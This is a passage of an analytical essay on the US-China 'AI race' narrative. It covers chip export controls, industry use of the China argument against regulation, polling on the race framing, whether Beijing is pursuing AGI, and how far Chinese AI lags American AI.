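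American officials saw the H800 as evidence of a gap in the controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of "skirting" them and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. China's state news agency, Xinhua, saw it as proof that the American blockade had failed and that sanctions only made Chinese firms more inventive. Online enthusiasts were less interested in national victory. Engineers on Zhihu cheered for DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software, while people on Reddit mostly discussed Nvidia's share price.

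Liu and Widder conclude that talk of a race and the policies it supports reinforce each other. Export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with it, and American officials then treated that success as a reason for more controls. American officials also argued that the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model made faster construction and more energy even more important, and neither government took it as a reason to build less.

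The comparison shows convincingly that the same event can support opposite stories. It is weaker evidence that the stories cause the policies, because a government that wanted tighter controls for military reasons would probably have interpreted the H800 the same way. Zhihu and Reddit users who follow AI models are also a poor sample of either country's public.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. At an event called "Winning the AI Race", Trump said that America had started the race and was going to win it. The plan recommended removing regulatory barriers, approving infrastructure projects faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. It also called for removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks, as Arbel and Tokson note. Removing them would not obviously help the United States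 outpace China.

### One race, two chip policies

The Action Plan says that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. David Sacks similarly defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This is a competition for customers that does not require AGI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

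The disagreement about AGI matters a great deal for chip policy. If AGI is a few years away and the first country to build it will dominate the others, every advanced chip China buys brings it closer to a permanent victory. Many Biden officials reasoned this way, and Anthropic has argued along similar lines. But if the contest is over whose technology the world uses, refusing to sell chips to China gives a competitor those customers. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China an incentive to make its own. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

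Some evidence supports Sacks's worry about incentives. According to a researcher at Harvard Kennedy School, Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for AI chips rose from under 10% before the 2022 controls to nearly 50% three years later. A larger share does not mean China has enough chips, however.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to decide case by case on licences to sell certain chips to China, which they had been refusing by default. Under the new policy, sales could not delay orders from American customers, and total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.

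On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been getting around the limits on buying chips by renting computing power in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a government measure of chip power. That is roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

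The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the owner later rents them to Chinese customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require licences too, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule but brought back some of its worldwide approach. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) calls the new rule the administration's most significant effort so far to regulate AI exports.

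John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as protection for America's lead in the race for "super intelligence", a term the administration now uses for AI in general, including ordinary data-centre chips. But a scandal may explain the rule's timing better than the race does. According to press reports that China rejects, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before over an affair with a woman whom American authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on Biden's National Security Council, thinks the controversy drove the rule.

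Doshi's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The rule had long been expected, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, and the House had passed a bill on remote access in January. The scandal more likely sped up the rule than caused it. On the day the department announced it, Trump defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

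### The China argument against regulation

At home, technology companies have used the race mainly to argue against regulation. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so the China argument may have had little effect on his decision.

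OpenAI used the argument much more broadly in its March 2025 recommendations for the Action Plan. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. The company warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" as it asked for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright restrictions on training data. Chinese developers may gain an advantage if they can train on books and articles that American developers cannot use freely. But copyright law also determines how much OpenAI has to pay publishers, and the company would want to pay less even if it had no Chinese competitors.

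In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The leader of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements told voters that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The chief executive of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, warned that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". The Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

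The industry then put more money into elections. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has launched two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and the other to support candidates in state elections.

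The same argument comes up in local disputes. The investor Kevin O'Leary wants to build a nine-gigawatt data centre in Box Elder County, Utah, where residents strongly oppose it. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes him warning on CNN that if people wanted China to take over "our democracy, our free speech", they should "just stop building data centers".

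The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the assumption that safety rules slow developers down much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and that environmental standards pushed carmakers to innovate. Much of the research he relies on is about environmental regulation, so it only suggests what might happen with AI. But opponents of regulation also have to show that a particular rule would delay developers enough to matter. Requiring a company to publish its safety plan, for example, is unlikely to erase its lead over China.

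State legislators have largely acted as though they agree. In 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York passed the RAISE Act, also aimed at developers of frontier models, and Illinois passed a frontier AI law too. The three large states passed these laws despite two years of industry warnings that they would help China. However, SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, and industry pressure may be part of the reason.

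### Who gains, and who believes it

The "beat China" message comes largely from inside the industry, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*. Defence contractors can use it to win military contracts, and model developers to resist regulation. Anthropic benefits when export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia would benefit from being allowed to sell to them. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. It reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

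Some of these companies and investors also have close ties to the people making policy. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology officials, was a managing director at Scale AI. Under Biden, the influence came more from think tanks and foundations. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded RAND, the Georgetown think tank and a programme that placed AI fellows in government. It had also given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer, which reports all this, discloses that the foundation is its main funder.

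Common Dreams concludes that the China threat is "nothing more than a performative manipulation" to sell an unpopular technology. It cites polls in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 71% opposed data centres in their area. These polls show why the industry might want to invoke a China threat, but they are little evidence of whether the people invoking it believe in it.

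There is good evidence that many people who make the race argument believe it. Matheny worked on catastrophic risks before he had any part in chip policy. The officials who wrote the 2022 controls imposed them on a powerful American industry, and large companies later lobbied against strengthening them. Biden's officials also kept returning to China in background interviews, and private remarks are better evidence of belief than speeches. Altman was already worried in 2015 about someone else building AGI first, although the competitor he named in his email to Musk was Google.

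Aschenbrenner's hedge fund could reflect sincere belief or self-interest. He stands to profit if people believe his essay, but anyone who believed it would probably make the same investments. The two motives often coexist, because people find it easier to believe arguments that also help their careers. Someone can sincerely fear China and still be wrong about what it is doing, so the premise needs checking whatever the motive.

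### What the public thinks

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arms-race messages in a 2019 report for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They surveyed 2,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some respondents read nothing else, while others read one of three short news articles:

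- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior security official.
- A risk article quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could increase the danger of a catastrophic war.
- A "common humanity" article gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (-0.05), so most people did not see investment and cooperation as alternatives.

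Neither the nationalist article nor the one quoting Hawking had a detectable effect. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment, by 27% according to the chapter on the experiment. GovAI's summary of the full report says support decreased "slightly", so the 27% probably doesn't mean a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

Race talk may still affect opinion. Every respondent, including those who read no article, had already read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect of hearing further arguments about a race and could not measure the effect of the race framing itself. Zhang and Dafoe also ran the experiment years before ChatGPT, when most people had thought much less about AI.

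More recent surveys measure opinion without testing how messages change it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership mattered more, but they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND infers that the worry reflects attitudes to China in general. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% of adults considered it very or extremely important for the United States to lead in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.

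Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey that asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Most voters in an earlier survey by the same firm had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down, so voters wanted both but put safety first when they had to choose.

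A poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) points the same way, though an artists' group campaigning for AI rules commissioned it. Support for military AI may also depend a good deal on attitudes to AI itself. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including China and the United States, found substantially more support for military AI among people who considered AI beneficial. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive.

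### Does the framing cause policy or decorate it?

People who accept the race framing disagree about whether to sell chips to China, which suggests that the framing doesn't determine policy. Their position depends more on how soon they expect AGI, and sometimes on whether they sell chips themselves. Many of the requests that companies justify by citing the race, such as lighter regulation and cheaper training data, are things they would want anyway, so the race doesn't seem to be their main reason for asking.

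The 2022 chip controls are better evidence of a real effect. They hurt an industry with plenty of influence in Washington, and it is hard to imagine officials imposing them without believing that leadership in AI was vital to national security. But ordinary fears about the Chinese military might have been enough to convince them of that, even if they didn't believe in a race to AGI.

The framing also seems to work better for some policies than for others. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This fits export controls, which are about China to begin with and which a few officials can write without a vote, but not the moratorium on state laws, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously despite warnings about China. Legislators hear from voters about AI's effects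 on jobs, children and electricity bills, and have to weigh the China argument against those concerns.

The race framing can limit which policies people consider, even when it does not determine which one they choose. The two sides of the chip debate agree on little except that the United States must stay ahead. Arbel and Tokson argue that options such as slowing frontier development or agreeing on safety standards become inconceivable if the only question is who finishes first.

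American talk of a race also affects debates in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant pointed out that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues worry that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold.

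## Is China trying to reach AGI first, and how far behind is it?

The case for racing assumes that China is trying to reach AGI before the United States does. Beijing's announced aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 doesn't prove this, because a country could lead by putting AI into more factories, hospitals and phones than anyone else, without building AGI. China's central government, provinces, cities, competing companies and scientific establishment also don't all have the same goals.

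### What Beijing has asked for

Beijing's most detailed instructions on AI are in the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, sent to every ministry and province in August 2025. Its numerical targets are for how widely AI is used. AI-enabled devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but the initiative does not define that rate. The State Council wants AI used in crop breeding, elder care, factory design and bidding for public contracts. The initiative also supports research on better models and very large computing clusters, but it does not mention AGI.

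China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets priorities for 2026 to 2030 and mentions AGI. One sentence encourages work on agents, robots and AI that handles text, images and sound, and refers to exploring paths toward AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which reviews all 30 of the plan's references to AI, finds the wording deliberately cautious. The word "explore" implies neither a deadline nor confidence in any one method.

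The plan added a reference to AGI, but most of its AI content concerns deployment, whereas the previous five-year plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the plan as treating AI as a general-purpose technology. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese developers were doing. The head of China's planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce over 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030, which could happen without AGI.

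President Xi Jinping describes AI in similar terms. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes him saying that AI could be an international public good and promising to help poorer countries acquire it. In July 2026 he gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and put openness at the centre of China's strategy. Kristy Loke, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), thinks this implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. A speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of what a government intends, but the instructions China's government gives its own ministries are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

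### The Chinese term for AGI

The Chinese term translated as AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general artificial intelligence". The computer scientist Pei Wang proposed it as an equivalent for AGI, according to William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*. But *tongyong* can also mean "general-purpose". The term can therefore describe a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, or merely one that does many jobs, like a chatbot, rather than a single job, like a face-recognition system. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English translations and says the right one depends on context.

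Much of the disagreement about China's aims comes from this ambiguity. The phrase was already in the 2017 national AI plan, which some analysts cite as the start of a state programme to build AGI. The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, used it in 2023. An article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* then explained it as general AI, as opposed to specialised AI. When the new Five-Year Plan appeared, a commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argued that it still meant "general-purpose".

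Hannas and Chang work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. They say their team has examined thousands of Chinese AI documents and that the writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is good evidence of how scientists use the terms, but officials may use them differently. One of CSET's own translators chose "general purpose AI" for at least one Chinese text.

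In the 2026 plan, though, "AGI" is probably the right translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan separately promotes "general-purpose large models", using a different phrase. If *tongyong rengong zhineng* also meant models with many uses, the plan would be proposing to explore a path to something Chinese companies already sell. Qian still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is close and will change everything.

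### What the companies want

Several heads of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much as Americans do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2025 that his company was betting on three paths to it: mathematics and coding, natural language, and multimodal AI, which works with images and sound as well as text. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reports that Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, has called AGI "a certainty" and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), wants to build a "brain" that can understand language and images, give it hands and feet, and have it keep learning from the results of its actions. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists leading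 figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent among the speakers.

Others in China are less interested in AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that competes mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China wants AI to solve practical problems of development while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions. At the Shanghai conference, Alvin Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several.

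Zhang spoke about AGI shortly before his company sold shares to the public, so he may have been trying to appeal to investors, as other executives have. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute, has complained that most people use the term to raise money, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*.

Companies and laboratories can also do the same work without mentioning AGI. MiniMax, which other Chinese developers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days and that it fed records of the system's work back into training. American companies would probably present these projects as early steps toward recursive self-improvement, but the institute described its project in terms of the AI Plus targets.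 Qian thinks neither organization was hiding anything, since automating software work is useful whatever one believes about AGI. But foreign analysts who search Chinese documents only for "AGI" would miss both projects.

American and Chinese AI companies differ more in their spending than in their rhetoric. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and Brookings considers it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to compete with that directly. Chinese customers pay for AI video, but chatbots and other text services earn little in China, so developers there increasingly depend on foreign revenue. DeepSeek has no conventional business model. Graylin says that it is now partly state-owned and that investors value it because they expect government support.

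Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know how much public money goes to AGI in particular. Hannas, who has collected official funding plans for large models and for alternative approaches, told The Washington Times (2025) that there are no exact figures.

### Why some scientists think AGI needs a body

Some of China's most prominent AI scientists doubt that a language model can become AGI by itself. A language model learns from text, so it learns the word "heavy" from sentences that contain it rather than from lifting things. These scientists think intelligence develops when an agent perceives the world, acts on it and learns from what happens. Researchers call a system that does this "embodied AI". Examples include robots, drones and self-driving cars, and Chinese researchers also apply the term to agents in simulated worlds.

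Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began working on embodied AI in the 1980s, expects three stages on the way to AGI: first language models interact with people, then agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally robots interact with the physical world. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, also thinks AI needs embodiment to understand physical things, but he expects large models to remain the foundation.

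These scientists also argue that robots can supply new data. The stock of human writing is finite, and Wu thinks an AI system trained only on a fixed stock is limited to what people have already expressed. A robot that drops a cup produces a new observation, and a thousand networked robots can share what each has learned. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that physical constraints should make such systems less likely to make things up, and that working alongside people might teach them social and emotional skills.

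The theory also suits China's circumstances. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, but China is very good at making robots cheaply. The chip shortage would be the main obstacle if AGI depended mainly on training ever larger models, but China has an advantage if it depends on experience in factories and homes. Qian suspects that Chinese developers believe the theory partly because it suits them. American companies with plenty of chips and few factories may favor larger models for a similar reason.

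The scientists could be wrong. GPT-6 Astra quickly learned unfamiliar games without a body, which is some evidence that models don't need one to acquire new skills. Chinese robots have good hardware but comparatively weak software, and training that software takes the kind of computing power that China lacks. Even if the scientists are right, robots gather experience in real time, so this path to AGI is likely to be slower than one in which software improves software. It would also lead to a different kind of AGI. Beijing could spend a decade trying to build a robot with human abilities while San Francisco's AI companies tried to build an automated researcher, and each could claim to have reached AGI first.

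### The case that China is serious about AGI

Hannas and his colleagues at CSET make the most sustained case that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI in earnest. An early CSET study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, examined papers that Chinese researchers published between 2018 and 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI. The study concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI were genuine.

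CSET's later work tracks Chinese government plans and state-funded institutes. Beijing's city government called for research on general agents, embodied AI and "brain-like" AI in 2023. In October 2024 the national standards library published a scale for grading embodied AI, with AGI as its final level. In February 2025 Beijing set out to develop over 100 key technologies, deploy about 10,000 robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan, or $13.8 billion. A month later Premier Li Qiang put embodied AI in his annual work report for the first time, and about ten provinces and cities included robots or embodied AI in theirs. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes top state-funded institutes exploring alternatives to large models. It also describes a pilot project to put AI into Wuhan's industry, commerce and social life, which its backers hope to extend across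 Hubei province and then the country.

Eric Schmidt and the retired general Jack Shanahan praised China for concentrating on applications. CSET replied that China was pursuing both applications and AGI. In its view, every robot put to work would be useful in itself and would also supply experience from which AGI might develop. If so, the adoption targets in AI Plus do not show that Beijing is uninterested in AGI.

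The Jamestown Foundation argues that Xi has treated frontier research and deployment as inseparable since 2018, when he urged scientists to enter AI's uncharted territory. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". That month, Zheng Nanning, a professor who believes AGI must perceive and adapt to the physical world, briefed the Politburo at a meeting Xi chaired.

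These analysts show convincingly that the Chinese state funds AGI research. Zhu's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has had support from two national ministries since 2020 and aims to build agents with people's core mental abilities. The Five-Year Plan's section on brain science also includes a project to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

The evidence that AGI is central to Chinese strategy is much weaker. Jamestown Foundation infers that Xi meant AGI in the 2018 speech, but he did not use the term. It also claims that the State Council made "applied AGI" a national benchmark in AI Plus, although the State Council wrote only about agents and AI-enabled devices. Some of its local examples depend on translation. Inner Mongolia's contest for applications of "general artificial intelligence" drew more than 120 companies, and that many companies in one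 province are more likely to have uses for a general-purpose model than to be developing AGI. Much of the policy on robots also makes sense without AGI, because China has a low birth rate and its workforce will shrink.

A government can fund AGI research without racing to build AGI, just as governments have funded nuclear fusion research for decades without treating every month as critical. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. CSET's description of several slow, varied research paths fits that contrast well.

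### A secret programme, or a sudden one

China could have a secret AGI programme or start one. It has run secret weapons programmes before, and the public record can't rule out another. But training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and some of the country's best engineers. China would have to find these for a hidden programme while its leading developers complain of shortages and train their best models on rented American hardware abroad. A small project testing unusual ideas would be much easier to hide, but less likely to overtake OpenAI.

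An open change of policy is easier to imagine. In 2018, within weeks of American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for", and a long campaign for self-reliance followed. The success of Chinese models could prompt another change. In 2026, The Wire China cited two strong new models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, as evidence against the idea that Chinese developers weren't focused on the frontier. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. But laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models. The companies may not have been told yet, officials may disagree, or the limits may be narrow.

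The best sign of a real race would be the government taking control of computing power and concentrating it. China doesn't have enough advanced chips to meet demand. If its leaders believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest, they would move most of those chips from rival companies, cloud services and provincial data centres to one or two laboratories, as China once concentrated scientists and materials on its nuclear weapons. This would also be harder to fake or conceal than a slogan, because the companies that lost their chips would notice.

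In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found no sign of a nationwide effort in China to centralise resources. Its *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a "believer" and a "skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI, grants the believer that DeepSeek's success had brought more high-level meetings and investment. But companies were adding DeepSeek's models to everything from WeChat to air conditioners, according to the passage reproduced in *Comprehensive up to date resources*.

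The government has since become more involved in managing computing power, mostly to distribute it more widely. Under AI Plus, an integrated national network would match supply with demand. The Five-Year Plan adds a platform for monitoring and scheduling computing power nationwide, along with feasibility studies for extremely large clusters. Beijing could use the platform to redirect capacity to a single project in an emergency. For now, the plan's stated purposes include cheaper computing for small and medium-sized businesses.

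Beijing's policy on imported chips is harder to reconcile with a sprint to AGI. Brookings reports that after Washington allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip better than anything China makes, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected a decisive contest within two or three years would have bought every H200 it could get. The limits suggest that Beijing was planning for a longer contest, in which a domestic chip industry matters more than next year's AI models.

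A few developments suggest that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. Paul Triolo expects the government to help decide which chip designers get the most advanced manufacturing capacity at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and the state now owns part of DeepSeek. But a state racing to AGI would give DeepSeek or Moonshot first access to Huawei's newest computing system. Triolo thinks its first users will instead be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud services, telecoms operators, state-owned companies, and laboratories that need Chinese hardware throughout.

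### Who is ahead?

Americans tend to judge the contest by the measures they care about most, which American Affairs lists as frontier benchmark scores, data centre size and forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The United States leads on the first two, but the comparison comes out differently on other measures.

| Measure | Figure | Who is ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Chinese developers made 7 of the 28 top models on the Artificial Analysis index, 10 March 2026 | United States | Caixin |
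| AI chips | Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, July 2026 | United States | Graylin and colleagues |
| Spending on AI | Four American companies announced $650 billion for 2026 | United States | Brookings |
| Electricity | China plans about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030 | China | 15th Five-Year Plan |
| Adoption | China's target for AI devices and agents is over 70% penetration by 2027 | Probably China, but this is a target | State Council |
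| Robots | Unitree, one Chinese company, made roughly 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025 | China in hardware | Graylin and colleagues |
| Open-weight models | Chinese models had more cumulative downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, 2026 | China | Brookings |
| Health data | One Chinese firm reported free access to data on about 300 million patients a year, July 2026 | China | Graylin and colleagues |

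The figure for model quality counts each country's strong models, so it doesn't measure the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one. It does show that China's position depends on more than DeepSeek. Apart from the United States, no other country had as many models near the top.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is still building nuclear plants, wind farms and long power lines from its western provinces. Electricity therefore limits Chinese AI much less than chips do. Developers in the United States can buy the chips but face slow grid connections and local opposition to data centres.

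CSET agrees with Schmidt and Shanahan that China is spreading AI through society faster than the United States. Chinese companies sell phones whose assistants can order food and book tickets, and their driverless taxi services are expanding in cities around the world. But a phone would still count toward a penetration target even if nobody used its assistant, and using AI widely doesn't necessarily mean gaining much from it.

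China's lead in robots is mostly in manufacturing them. More than 200 robotics firms exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026, and participants expected many to fail or merge within two years. Unitree is the only one that can currently ship worldwide and provide support, but people still do about 80% of its assembly by hand, and its software and training work is limited. Graylin suggests judging Chinese robots by improvements in their software instead of the number shipped.

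China's strongest lead abroad is in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers from Japan to Africa build on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap". The download figures somewhat overstate China's position, because they leave out closed models, which include most of the best American ones. They also don't measure who earns money from AI. But David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and by that definition developers' choices of model matter more than benchmark scores.

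### Why estimates of the lag differ

China appears to be months behind the United States in frontier models, and it is several years behind in chips. DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025, nearly matched GPT-5 on complex reasoning and agentic tasks, according to Brookings. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August, so DeepSeek was roughly four months behind on those tasks. Congressional projections have China making a chip equivalent to Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after Nvidia began selling it.

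Even for models alone, the size of the gap depends on what one measures and when. A Chinese model can catch up on mathematics and remain well behind at running a long software project. The gap looks small just after a big Chinese release such as Kimi K3, and larger a few weeks later if an American company has released something better. An average over several years is steadier, but it could hide a recent change.

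Some Chinese models may also score better than their developers' own research would justify because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to acquire some of its abilities cheaply. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale with its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar attempts. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of the result, because it has limits and Chinese developers publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. A developer that relied heavily on distillation could stay close behind the leaders but would struggle to overtake them.

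Public comparisons also leave out models that companies withhold from the public. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model led to a debate in Washington over how to control access to frontier systems, and the public got a counterpart with safeguards, Fable 5. If American companies withhold their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag is larger than the published one. The reports about restricting unreleased Chinese models suggest that Chinese companies also withhold some.

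Finally, a country with fewer chips can come close to the frontier by concentrating them on one training run, but still have too few to serve millions of people or run thousands of agents at once. Benchmark scores would show almost none of this disadvantage, but it would matter a great deal if, as Aschenbrenner expects, the first country with AGI runs huge numbers of copies as researchers.

### What export controls have done to Chinese developers

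American export controls have made Chinese AI slower and more expensive to develop, but they have not kept Chinese companies away from the frontier. People at the Shanghai conference repeatedly told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and one described them as "less than H100", referring to a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Developers who use Chinese chips also spend engineering time adapting and tuning software written for Nvidia's hardware.

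Most Chinese developers have therefore kept using Nvidia chips where they can. According to Graylin, they train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell-class chips, through partners outside China. Moonshot has allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia. Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips, but Triolo expects Moonshot to prefer Nvidia for its largest training runs as long as it has a dependable supply, because its researchers can work faster with Nvidia's chips.

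Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips so they work like one computer. This is a workable but costly way to train large models, and it does less to reduce the cost of answering each user's question. Huawei planned to have the full system ready in the last quarter of 2026. Chinese contacts told Graylin that China was about five years away from usable home-built EUV machines, which print the finest circuits.

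Scarcity has also pushed developers to use hardware more efficiently. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each piece of text, which saves computation. DeepSeek's V3.2 saves more by attending only to selected parts of a long document. Moonshot trains a model to work with numbers stored in four bits instead of the usual sixteen or more, so it needs much less memory. Chinese developers would have wanted cheaper models anyway, and American companies use some of the same techniques. But the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to put efficiency first, and the results help explain why their models are popular abroad.

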